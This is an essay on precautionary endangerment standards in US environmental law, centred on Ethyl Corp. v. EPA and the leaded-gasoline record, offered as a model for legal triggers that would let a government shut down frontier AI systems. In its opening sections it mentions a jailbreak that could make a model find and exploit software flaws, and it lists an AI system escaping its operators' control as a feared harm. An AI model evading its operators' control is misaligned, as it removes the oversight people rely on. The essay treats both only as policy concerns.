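# Precautionary endangerment standards from environmental law as a model for AI emergency triggers

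## What an endangerment standard is and how a legal trigger works

An endangerment standard is a condition in a statute that lets a government act once it shows that something threatens the public, without proof that harm has occurred. Several United States environmental laws contain one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used such standards in the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, to cut the lead in gasoline in the 1970s and to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles after 2009. Laws of this kind are called precautionary statutes because they allow action before the threatened harm happens or is certain to happen.

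"Endanger" has its everyday meaning here. A hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, gave this example in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the leading case on the standard.

A trigger is the condition that a government must meet before it may use a legal power. An endangerment standard is one type of trigger. Other triggers depend on an event, such as a death or a spill. Lawmakers who want a power to shut down dangerous AI systems have to choose between an endangerment standard and a trigger that depends on an event.

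### The question for AI

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Both were frontier models, the term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models everywhere for about two and a half weeks. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado 2026) traces the order to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that would have let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and also worked on other models already in use.

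The department presented its evidence orally and settled the matter in private letters. It lifted the order on June 30 without publishing why it had issued the order or what had resolved its concern. Maldonado is a critic of the order, and public accounts of the dispute conflict, but her complaint about the missing standard is valid regardless of who was right about the jailbreak.

Lawmakers had still not agreed on a federal framework for AI in July, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Two bills from that month would create a shutdown power, with different triggers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents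 an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In late November, the first bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, was still trying to get it passed in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and what would justify its use.

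A government that may halt frontier development in an emergency needs a test for when an emergency exists. Evidence of harm already done is the simplest test, but it would come too late for the gravest harms people fear from AI, such as help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

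A trigger can therefore go wrong through a false alarm, where officials act when there is no real danger, or through a missed danger, where they fail to act when there is one. Both errors cause harm. Hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline, and they would have faced the same disruption whether or not the jailbreak was a serious threat.

### From statute to court

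In environmental law, Congress writes a trigger into a statute and attaches a power or duty to it. An agency, which is a specialised body of the executive branch, decides whether the trigger's condition is met. It studies the evidence and makes a finding, a formal, reasoned determination that the condition holds. If the condition is danger, the finding is called an endangerment finding. The power or duty then takes effect, and people who object can go to court.

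Congress delegates in this way largely because agencies have technical expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Critics object that agency officials are less directly accountable to voters than members of Congress are. Congress can address some of that criticism by giving more precise directions, which leave an agency less room to make its own policy. In an endangerment standard, that room depends heavily on the wording of a short phrase.

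A finding usually leads to rulemaking, in which an agency writes regulations with the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, sets the default steps. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes a final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments, and the rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. White House officials review significant rules before publication, and the most economically important ones need a cost-benefit analysis. An agency may go straight to a final rule when the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

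The last step is judicial review. A court may strike down a rule that violates the Constitution, exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency, skips a required procedure, or is arbitrary or capricious. The arbitrary-or-capricious ground matters most when the dispute is about evidence. Arbitrary-and-capricious review is deferential. As the D.C. Circuit described it in 1976, judges presume that the agency acted validly, may not substitute their own judgment, and must uphold a decision that has a rational basis. They must still study the record closely enough to know whether it has one. Courts can also order an agency to take a step that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

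When an agency rescinds a finding, it can also remove the rules based on it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program describes EPA's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases as the basis of federal greenhouse-gas regulation. On February 18, 2026, EPA published its rescission of that finding and, in the same action, removed all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. States, cities and nonprofit groups have challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit.

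### The parts of a trigger

A legal trigger can specify eight things: what harm it covers, how likely that harm must be, what evidence counts, who decides, whether action is then optional or required, what the government may order, how long the measure lasts, and how it ends. One provision of the Clean Air Act, *42 USC 7671n* on the ozone layer, covers most of these in a single sentence. It requires the EPA Administrator to promptly regulate any substance or activity that in the Administrator's judgment "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if that effect may in turn reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare.

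The standard covers only harm to "public health or welfare". Such limits have practical effects. Until 1990 the Act's emergency power, section 303, covered only "the health of persons", according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. In guidance on that power, EPA (1999) quoted a Senate committee's reason for widening it, which was that toxic emissions might drift from a facility into undeveloped land and threaten the plants and animals there, even if no one could readily demonstrate an immediate threat to people.

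The ozone sentence applies a likelihood test to two links, the one between the activity and the stratosphere and the one between the stratosphere and human welfare. Drafters can require more certainty about one link than the other. The 1970 provision on car exhaust, for example, allowed EPA to act on an emission "likely" to contribute to air pollution that endangers the public. Lead manufacturers argued that this wording let EPA regulate dangers that were merely likely. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that "likely" described the exhaust's contribution to the pollution and that EPA still had to determine that the pollution was dangerous.

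The ozone sentence contains no evidence requirement beyond its reference to the Administrator's judgment, but other provisions require more. Before regulating a fuel additive on health grounds, EPA had to consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence available to it. Before using its emergency power, EPA must have received evidence of the danger and must try to confirm that its information is accurate.

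Once the Administrator finds a danger, the word "shall" requires the Administrator to act. The fuel-additive provision used "may", so EPA could find a danger and do nothing about it. A duty to act lets outsiders sue when an agency stalls, which offers some protection against missed dangers. But it also requires the agency to regulate even when a regulation would do little good.

A trigger can also limit what the government may order. EPA could "control or prohibit" a fuel additive, but before prohibiting one it had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger the public as much or more. Maldonado proposes a similar requirement for AI. Before the government restricts an American model that runs on its developer's servers, she argues, it should show that the dangerous capability is not already available from foreign models or from models whose weights anyone can download. If it is,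 users will move to a system that no US authority can switch off.

The ozone sentence contains no time limit and no provision for ending the controls. An ordinary regulation stays in force until somebody removes it, and an agency generally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal its own rule. That protects rules from quick reversal, but it would be a poor fit for a shutdown order that officials issued in a hurry on partial evidence. An emergency law therefore needs to address the last two matters on the list explicitly.

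### How the wording moves the threshold

Congress has used several phrases for danger, and small differences among them change what an agency must show.

| Wording | Where Congress used it | What the agency must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "adverse effect" | Clean Air Act section 108 (1970 text), on common air pollutants | Actual harm, on the D.C. Circuit's 1976 reading | National air quality standards within a year, then state plans |
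| "will endanger" | Section 211 (1970 text), on fuel additives | A significant risk of harm, on EPA's reading, which the D.C. Circuit accepted in 1976 | EPA may control or prohibit the additive |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | The ozone provision, among others | A reasonable expectation of danger | For ozone, EPA must promptly write regulations |
| "imminent and substantial endangerment" | Section 303, on emergencies | A serious risk that exists now, even if the harm itself lies years off, on EPA's reading | A lawsuit or an emergency order |

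Until Congress reworded it in 1977, section 108 required evidence of actual harm before EPA could list a pollutant, which is a demanding test for a public health law. The D.C. Circuit explained the test by pointing to the consequences of listing. EPA had to issue national standards within a year, and the states then had to meet them on a mandatory timetable, with health taking precedence over cost and existing technology. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted firm proof before imposing these requirements and put its caution into a later step, where EPA had to set the standards with an adequate margin of safety. The same reasoning could guide an AI statute, where evidence too thin for a long halt to all training might still support a brief restriction on one model.

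"Imminent and substantial endangerment" sounds like the strictest of the endangerment phrases, and some authority supports that reading. In a 1975 water pollution case, the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took plain "endangering" to mean a lesser risk than the longer phrase. EPA reads the longer phrase broadly. In its view, the risk must be imminent, but the harm may take years to appear or may never come, and a risk is "substantial" if there is reasonable cause for concern, with no need to estimate a number of deaths. EPA is interpreting its own power here, and it relies on cases under other environmental statutes. Its guidance also cites a contrary decision from 1985, in which the Seventh Circuit wrote that a similar power over hazardous waste "applies only in emergency situations". An AI bill that used the phrase would be open to the same disagreement about what it means.

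### Rulemaking and emergency orders

Triggers also differ in speed. A regulatory trigger starts a rulemaking, while an emergency trigger permits an emergency order, which is binding, usually temporary, and stops or restricts an activity at once.

The leaded gasoline rule shows how long the regulatory route can take. EPA gave notice in January 1971 that it was considering limits. It proposed a rule in February 1972, issued a revised proposal in January 1973, and adopted the final rule on November 28, 1973, a month after a court gave it 30 days to decide. Manufacturers sued, and a panel of judges set the rule aside in December 1974. The full D.C. Circuit upheld it on March 19, 1976, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June. The final rule took 34 months from the first notice, and the litigation brought the total to more than five years. The rule itself called for a gradual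 reduction over five years.

An emergency order under section 303 takes effect as soon as EPA issues it. The agency must first consult state and local authorities, and it may issue an order only when a lawsuit could not assure prompt protection. The order lapses after 60 days unless EPA has sued by then.

The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted nineteen days, so a procedure like the one for leaded gasoline would have been too slow. Drafters of an AI statute would have to model its speed and time limits on emergency orders. These orders have produced much less law on what danger means, in part because EPA has seldom issued them. By April 1999, it had used the broader version of section 303 that Congress enacted in 1990 against a specific source only three times. Rulemaking, above all the fight over lead, has produced fuller reasoning about what danger means and how much evidence is enough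 to show it.

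## What counts as danger: Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Refiners began adding lead compounds to gasoline in 1923 to prevent engine knock, in which fuel explodes too early in the cylinder. This let carmakers build more efficient engines, and by 1976 about 90 percent of American gasoline contained the compounds. Lead is poisonous in high concentrations, and people can absorb it from the air. EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the lead in the air came from car exhaust. The makers of the compounds contested little of this, but they disputed how much of the lead from exhaust ended up in people's blood, where it mixed with lead from food and, in some city children, from flakes of old paint.

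Section 211(c)(1)(A) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970 with lead in mind, let EPA control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emission products "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA's first proposal under this power drew heavy criticism from scientists and other federal agencies. The agency then concluded that it could not identify a precise dangerous amount of airborne lead, and instead asked how much airborne lead added to people's total exposure and whether that total was too high.

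The final rule of November 1973 required the average lead content of gasoline to fall to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years. The first limit, due in January 1975, was 1.7 grams, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975). EPA based the rule on a finding that lead emissions "present a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children. Four makers of lead additives, including the Ethyl Corporation, and an association of refiners sued.

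A panel of the D.C. Circuit initially struck the rule down by two votes to one. Judge Wilkey wrote that EPA had to show that car exhaust added "a measurable increment" of lead to the body, and that this increment caused a significant health hazard. He saw no real distinction between actual and potential harm, because cars had been emitting lead for decades and the only convincing proof that the emissions would hurt people was that they already had. He added that professional gamblers would smile at the idea of assessing risks on anything except facts. On his reading, an endangerment standard would have worked much like a trigger that depends on an event.

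The full court voted six to three to rehear the case and then reversed the panel five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) identifies Chief Judge Bazelon as the swing vote. Bazelon joined Wright's opinion but wrote separately about how judges should review technical evidence. The leading case on endangerment was therefore decided by a single vote, and the four dissenters disagreed with the majority about both the statute and the evidence.

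### Why "endanger" does not require past harm

Wright began with the everyday meaning of "endanger", which he illustrated with plagues and hurricanes. Ethyl objected that everyone knows hurricanes do damage, whereas no community had experienced a disaster from car exhaust. Wright thought this objection supported EPA, because a new kind of threat has no past disasters to learn from, and Congress had written the provision so that the public would not have to suffer one first. To Wilkey's point about past experience, he replied that emissions had been at their current level for at most 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime of exposure to appear.

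His second argument contrasted "endanger" with "adverse effect" in section 108 of the same Act. Since "adverse effect" there meant actual harm, he inferred that Congress meant something else by "endanger". Section 109 supported him because it refers to "known or anticipated adverse effects", which shows that Congress knew how to include future harm in that phrase.

The contrast created a difficulty. Less than three weeks before *Ethyl* was decided, a federal court in New York had ruled that EPA must list lead under section 108 because the agency had already determined that lead had an adverse effect on health. The Environmental Law Reporter pointed out that the evidence in *Ethyl* showed only a significant risk of harm. If Wright read section 108 correctly, that evidence could not have justified listing lead.

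The third argument came from the drafting history. The House of Representatives had passed a version that required EPA to act on "specific findings derived from relevant medical and scientific evidence". Rep. Staggers, who chaired the committee behind the bill, told the House that the government could remove lead from gasoline if it had proved by facts that lead was dangerous. The conference committee, which reconciled the House and Senate bills, deleted the requirement, and the final text required EPA only to consider the evidence.

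Congress did keep a findings requirement in the next clause, on additives that damage emission-control devices. Wright reasoned that engineers can establish as a fact whether lead ruins a catalytic converter, but danger is a risk, and deciding whether a risk is significant requires judgment. He concluded that Congress had deleted the findings requirement for danger because it expected EPA to make that judgment.

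This is an inference, since the committee did not explain the change, as the D.C. Circuit acknowledged. It is still more persuasive than Wilkey's view that the duty to consider medical evidence was a duty to decide on that evidence alone, which would have restored much of what the committee had removed.

The manufacturers' best textual argument was Ethyl's claim that the word "will" raised the degree of certainty EPA had to reach. Wright replied that Congress could have used a stronger phrase, such as "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment", but had not. He read "will" as requiring only that the agency find a danger, not something less. That reading gives the word very little effect, and Congress replaced "will" with looser language the following year.

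Wright also relied on deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of the statute it administers. He wrote that even if the judges had not fully agreed with EPA's reading of "will endanger", they would have owed it considerable deference.

### Probability and severity

Ethyl also argued that even if EPA did not have to prove that harm had occurred, the harm at least had to be probable. *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* supported this reading, defining "endanger" as bringing someone into peril of "probable harm or loss".

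Wright admitted this but declined to adopt a fixed probability. He noted that in old Iowa divorce cases, where a spouse had to prove treatment that "endangers the life", judges had accepted the slightest possibility of death. One court found a life endangered because the spouse had lost needed rest and peace of mind. These cases are weak support for a pollution rule, because the judges were stretching a statute that offered few grounds for divorce, but they do show that "endanger" has no settled probability in law.

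His main reason was that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A small chance of a great harm can therefore endanger the public, and so can a large chance of a smaller harm.

This can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size, and *T* a threshold. The government may act when

*p* × *H* ≥ *T*

or, put another way, when *p* is at least *T* divided by *H*. The required probability falls as the harm grows.

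The formula comes from a summary of the case, Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, which describes danger, "within reasonable limits", as the product of the two magnitudes. Wright's opinion contains no equation and no value for the threshold, but he came close to the formula when he wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

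Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold is ten expected cases of serious poisoning.

| People poisoned if the harm occurs | Probability needed before the government may act |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000 |

Ethyl's test would have required a probability above 50 percent in every row. A fixed threshold like this misses the most expected harm when the stakes are highest. The government could have acted on a 60 percent chance of poisoning 20 people, an expected 12 victims, but not on a 40 percent chance of poisoning a million, an expected 400,000.

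The formula has the opposite weakness, because an official could use it to justify almost anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. If the possible harm is a billion poisonings, the required probability falls to 1 in 100 million, and nobody can tell a risk that small from no risk at all.

Wright saw the problem and said in a footnote that the principle "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited a case in which the D.C. Circuit had found the worst class of nuclear reactor accident so improbable that the Atomic Energy Commission needed to give it only minimal attention in an environmental study. At the other extreme, he wrote, even the certainty of a trivial harm might not justify government action. The rule therefore requires some minimum probability and some minimum severity, but Wright put no number on either. The reactor case is a limited guide to how remote a harm can be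 and still count as a danger, because it concerned the contents of a study and not a power to regulate.

An agency can't simply calculate an answer from the formula, for two further reasons. Multiplying requires a common scale of harm, and Wright refused to say whether cancer or lead poisoning was worse, calling the comparison a "bizarre exercise in balancing horrors". The threshold may also depend on the scope of the regulation. Wright wrote that the threatened harm had to be significant enough to justify "health-based regulation of national impact", which suggests that a less significant harm might justify a narrower measure.

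### Reserve Mining and the softened remedy

Wright's main precedent was a case in which nobody could estimate the probability of harm. The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The federal government and three states sued to stop it. In 1973 they began to argue that the waste contained fibers very similar to asbestos. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake, and the plant also released fibers into the air.

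Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled it, but nobody knew whether swallowing it also did. Studies of asbestos workers suggested it might. The workers had died of gastrointestinal cancer at two to three times the expected rate, and one explanation was that they had coughed up fibers and swallowed them. But when researchers examined tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the lake water for at least 15 years, they found virtually no fibers that could have come from the plant.

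The trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days. In April 1974 he found a substantial danger to health and ordered the discharges to stop at once, which meant closing the plant. The Eighth Circuit suspended his order two days later and decided the appeal in March 1975.

Judge Bright (1975), writing for a unanimous court in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that evidence supporting "a reasonable medical concern" was enough to meet the water pollution law's test of "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The concern was based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the fibers in the water could cause cancer. The court acknowledged that harm could not be called more likely than not and that no one could forecast that cancer rates would rise.

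The discharge would have failed Ethyl's test of probable harm, but it met the Eighth Circuit's test because the possible harm was cancer. The judges could not multiply probability by severity, because the medical evidence gave them no figure for the probability. They took from the idea of reciprocal elements only the principle that a grave harm can make up for a low and uncertain probability.

*Reserve Mining* is less independent as a precedent than it looks. The Eighth Circuit took its account of "endanger" from Wright's dissent on the *Ethyl* panel, published a little over six weeks earlier. When Wright cited the Eighth Circuit's decision as directly on point a year later, he was relying in part on his own reasoning. Still, five judges of another court had examined that reasoning under a different statute and adopted it without dissent.

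The weakness of the evidence mattered more when the court chose a remedy. Bright weighed the uncertain health effects against the predictable effects of closing a plant that employed more than 3,000 people and produced about 12 percent of the country's iron ore. The workers' union argued that illness caused by long unemployment might be more certain than harm from the water or the air. The court ruled that the trial judge had abused his discretion by closing the plant immediately. It kept the order against the discharges but gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land.

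The court treated the fibers in the air more strictly because the evidence of danger was stronger there, with studies linking cancer to inhaling asbestos. It required the company to begin work on emission controls at once and bring the fiber count down to the level of an ordinary city such as St. Paul. Although one plant was releasing the same kind of fiber by two routes, the court set a faster timetable for the route with the better-supported risk. Either side could ask for a new timetable if significant new science changed the assessment.

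The drawback of splitting the decision this way is that a mild remedy, while limiting the damage from a false alarm, prolongs exposure if the danger is real. The deadline for ending the discharge into the lake eventually became April 15, 1980, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*. That was five years after a court had found that the discharge endangered health. The towns had filtered water in the meantime, which made the delay easier to defend.

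Wright used *Reserve Mining* to show how modest EPA's position on lead was. EPA had found a "significant" risk, which he considered much more certain than the risk in that case, and lead poisoning was also a severe harm. EPA had also ordered a gradual reduction in lead additives to a level it considered safe, rather than a ban.

### Adding up the sources

The remaining dispute was about what EPA had to find dangerous. Ethyl argued that lead from exhaust had to endanger health "in and of itself", without counting the lead people took in from other sources. EPA had found that people's total lead intake was dangerous and that gasoline contributed significantly to it.

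Wright answered with an example. Suppose airborne lead alone would give a person 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, a level that would not be dangerous. If the person's diet adds another 30, the total is 60, which he called a definite threat to health; symptoms of lead poisoning could appear at 50 to 60, particularly in people with anemia.

Under Ethyl's test, EPA could not regulate leaded gasoline to protect this person, because the airborne lead is harmless on its own. The same reasoning would stop any agency with power over lead in food from limiting it. Each source could escape regulation because the others also contributed, and the person would still be ill. Wright wrote that measuring exhaust in isolation was as useful as asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill does in an overdose. He thought leaded paint was the only source that might be dangerous by itself.

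The statute gave Ethyl little support. The company noted that section 202, on vehicle emissions, covers pollutants that "contribute to" dangerous air pollution, while section 211 lacks those words. Wright replied that the words concern what makes up the polluted air, not whether that air must be dangerous on its own, apart from lead in food or paint. Ethyl also quoted Senator Baker's reference to emissions that endanger health "in and of themselves". In context, the senator was distinguishing additives that harm people directly from additives that damage emission-control devices.

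Even the panel that struck down the rule had rejected Ethyl's extreme argument that EPA must ignore other sources of lead. Wilkey called this "preposterous", since most of the lead in the body came from food and drink. But he wanted EPA to identify how much of that lead came from exhaust and show that this amount caused a significant hazard when added to the rest. EPA had already said that it could not specify a dangerous amount of airborne lead. Wright required less precision, allowing EPA to act if exhaust significantly increased people's total exposure and so caused a significant risk of harm.

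The cumulative approach also meant that the manufacturers would bear the whole cost of solving a problem they had only partly caused. Diet was the largest source of lead for most people, but the lead in food came from the soil, and nobody knew how to remove the lead. EPA chose gasoline because it was the easiest significant source to cut. In Wright's example, halving the airborne contribution would lower the total from 60 to 45, below the range in which symptoms could appear, without any change in diet.

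Wright did not say how large a contribution must be to be significant. On a purely cumulative view, EPA could regulate a source that added 1 microgram to a dangerous total of 60. The requirement of a significant increase seems to rule that out, but the court had no reason to set a threshold in a case about the source of nearly all the lead in the air.

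## How much evidence was enough: the record on leaded gasoline

When EPA limited the lead in gasoline, it conceded that the evidence did not show that lead from exhaust, by itself, was harming anyone's health. The judges who upheld the rule decided that the Clean Air Act did not require such proof. They still had to determine what EPA had to show instead, and whether its record of more than 10,000 pages was enough.

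In his majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Wright gave four reasons why firmer evidence did not exist. The doses were low, so harm might take a lifetime to appear. Researchers had no unexposed comparison group because everyone breathed some lead. They could hardly isolate the effect of exhaust because people also took in lead from food and paint. And they could not ethically speed up the research by giving people large doses of lead.

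Each research method avoided some of these obstacles but faced others. Toxicologists can choose the dose they give to animals, but must guess how the results carry over to humans. Epidemiologists study people in ordinary life, but the correlations they find cannot prove causes. Clinical researchers can control what volunteers breathe, but can study only a few people, at doses that will not hurt them.

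### What an agency may reason from

Wright held that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" in a case like this one, where the statute was precautionary, the science was unsettled, the rule protected public health and an expert agency had made the decision. EPA could draw conclusions from:

- relationships between facts that it suspected but could not fully substantiate
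- trends among facts
- theoretical projections from imperfect data
- preliminary data that scientists would not yet certify as fact

EPA still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". Its conclusions had to be rational, and it had to justify them. Wright took this duty from an earlier fuel case, *Amoco Oil Co. v. EPA* (1974). Under *Amoco*, an agency must support factual claims with facts, but for predictions and assessments of risk it must give the court "adequate reasons and explanations".

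The manufacturers wanted EPA to rely on scientific fact alone. Wright replied in a footnote that scientists usually don't call something a fact until the probability of error is below 5 percent, while a civil jury may accept anything it finds more likely than not. He thought an agency writing rules should have at least as much freedom as a jury.

This comparison is rough. The 5 percent test limits how often chance alone would produce a result if no real relationship existed, so passing it does not make a result 95 percent likely to be true. Wright's broader point still holds, because courts routinely act on evidence that would not settle a scientific question.

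### How many people had too much lead

EPA argued that many people already had too much lead in their blood, that they absorbed a significant amount of it from the air, and that city children swallowed more of it in dust.

The US Public Health Service treated 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as unequivocal poisoning and recommended an immediate medical evaluation at 50 to 79. For adults and older children, it considered 40 a sign of undue absorption. EPA adopted 40 as the level it was "prudent" to stay below, while admitting that the figure was not a sharp line between health and disease. The manufacturers answered that scientists were unsure how such levels affected people. Wright accepted the figure because a precautionary statute lets an agency set its warning level below the level of known damage.

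EPA had more trouble showing how many people were above 40. The manufacturers did not dispute that many children were, including perhaps 25 percent of preschool children in substandard housing, though they blamed paint. EPA had much less evidence for adults. The Seven Cities Study, which EPA helped fund, tested 1,935 people and found three with levels of 40 or more. A study sponsored by DuPont, one of the manufacturers, found one such person in 150, and the researchers believed he drank moonshine whiskey.

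EPA relied instead on studies of police officers, mail carriers, parking attendants and others who worked near traffic. The manufacturers said these workers were not typical of the public. Wright thought they gave an early warning, because they breathed the same street air as everyone else but for more hours a day. He added that epidemiological studies miss real effects more often than they find false ones, because uncontrolled differences between people tend to hide a relationship.

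Judge Wilkey, who wrote the main dissent, made the stronger argument in this exchange. EPA had faulted the Seven Cities Study for ignoring differences in diet. That flaw could hide a link between lead in the air and lead in the blood, but it would not change how many people tested above 40. Wilkey also objected that EPA had never made the early-warning argument, which the majority had supplied itself.

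### How much lead came from the air

EPA began its case on absorption with a calculation. In an earlier experiment by a researcher named Kehoe, a man who ate 600 micrograms of lead a day had reached a blood level of 40. The body absorbs about 10 percent of the lead in food, so he was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. EPA asked how much lead the air would have to contain to bring an ordinary person to the same total:

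*A* = *F* + (*C* × *V* × *r*)

Here *A* is the lead a person absorbs in a day, *F* is the part that comes from food, *C* is the concentration of lead in the air, *V* is the volume of air the person breathes in a day, and *r* is the fraction of inhaled lead that enters the blood. EPA's "standard" man breathed 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbed 30 percent of the lead in it. At 5 micrograms per cubic meter, a concentration found in parts of several large cities, he would absorb 30 micrograms a day from the air. If he absorbed another 30 from food, his total would be 60, and his blood would reach the warning level within a year.

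The result depends on the assumptions. A man who absorbed only 20 micrograms from food would need air with about 6.7 micrograms per cubic meter to reach the same total. EPA ran the calculation with several values, and in at least half the cases the air in parts of some cities contained enough lead to produce a blood level of 40.

The manufacturers said this revived an equation that EPA had abandoned, which was supposed to predict people's blood lead directly from the lead in the air around them. Wright answered that EPA was now calculating only what would happen under stated conditions. He could also compare the calculation with measurements.

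| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found | Main weakness or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany chamber study | Prisoners who volunteered to breathe air with 10.9, 3.2 or 0.2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, 23 hours a day | Blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks at the highest dose and from 19 to 25 in 11 weeks at the middle dose, with no significant change at the lowest | Nobody reached 40, and the particles differed from those in exhaust |
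| Pilot isotope study | Lead from air and lead from food in one man's blood over 160 days, in air with 2 micrograms per cubic meter | About 28 percent came from the air | It had one subject, plus early results from a second |
| Daines study | Women living 3.7, 38.1 and 121.9 meters from a highway | Average blood levels were 23.1, 17.4 and 17.6 | In a second neighborhood, women at 33.5 and 457 meters had similar levels |
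| Seven Cities Study | Residents of seven cities and their suburbs | Blood lead did not track air lead from city to city, but city residents had more than suburban ones | Nobody measured lead in food |
| DuPont-sponsored study | Taxi drivers and company employees in four cities | Overall there was no significant link, but Los Angeles drivers had about 25 percent more lead than office workers who breathed half as much | Nobody measured lead in food |
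| Japanese study | Urban and rural areas with much cleaner air than US cities | Blood lead rose slightly but significantly with urbanization | It was an unpublished draft, and nobody monitored individuals' exposure |
| London taxi study | Day and night drivers | There was no significant difference | Nobody measured lead in the air |

The two clinical experiments were the strongest evidence. EPA had calculated that people breathing air with 2 micrograms of lead per cubic meter would get 29 percent of their absorbed lead from the air, and the isotope researchers measured 28 percent. The manufacturers objected that no prisoner in the chamber study had reached a blood lead level of 40, even in air with twice as much lead as in the most polluted cities. Wright replied that the experiment had lasted 18 weeks, whereas EPA was worried about a lifetime of exposure, and that the manufacturers were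 objecting to the researchers' stopping before the subjects were poisoned.

Lead levels in the air explain the apparent contradiction in the Daines results. Lead concentrations fell by more than 60 percent within the first 30 meters of the road, and both groups in the second neighborhood lived farther away than that. They breathed nearly the same air, so EPA had no reason to expect a difference between them.

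Wilkey focused on the field studies. EPA had dismissed comparisons between cities because nobody had measured diet, but then relied on comparisons between cities and suburbs that also lacked diet data. He asked how diet could be a problem in comparing New York with Philadelphia but not in comparing Harlem with Scarsdale, a rich suburb. Wright answered that the study had treated diet and climate as less important within one metropolitan area. He added that the lead in food comes mainly from soil, so where food was grown might matter more than what it cost. Neither judge had data on what city and suburban residents ate.

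The Seven Cities figures were also weaker support than they first seemed. When EPA reanalyzed the data, it found less than one chance in 1,000 that the link between lead in air and lead in blood was a coincidence. But Carl Shy, an EPA scientist, estimated that air lead explained only 3 percent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb. Both findings can be right if the link was real but small.

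### Why inconclusive studies could add up

Wright thought a decision could rest on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", and he did not look for one study that settled the matter. He quoted a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1850 that inferences from independent sources strengthen one another.

That holds only if the sources are independent. Suppose three studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly showing a link between lead in the air and lead in the blood. If their errors have separate causes, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If one shared defect causes all the errors, the chance stays at 20 percent however many studies there are.

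Most of the field studies did not control for lead in food. The chamber researchers did so by feeding every group the same food, and the isotope researchers by putting a chemical tracer in the food. These experiments had few subjects and artificial conditions, problems the field studies did not have. Because the studies had different weaknesses, together they supported EPA's conclusion that people absorbed a significant amount of lead from the air more strongly than any one of them did alone. EPA's claim about the number of overexposed adults was not supported by such varied evidence.

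### The dust that children ate

EPA admitted that its argument about dust was a hypothesis. It reasoned that city dust was full of lead, that most of this lead came from exhaust, that many small children eat dirt, and that these children would absorb the lead.

Dust normally contains 2 to 200 parts of lead per million, but city dust averaged 1,636 at residential sites and 2,413 at commercial ones. About half of children between one and three eat things that are not food, a habit called pica. Researchers in Rochester, New York, had found leaded dust on the hands of inner-city children with raised blood lead. In Newark, New Jersey, children who lived within 100 feet of busy roads had more lead in their blood than children farther away, and the level rose with the traffic.

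The Newark result changed during 1973. In May the investigators found no significant relationship between blood lead and traffic, and wrote, "We only wish our results were more positive." By November they had added more children with low blood lead, and the relationship appeared. A larger sample can reveal a real effect that a smaller one misses, but a result that changes like this needs outside scrutiny before anyone relies on it.

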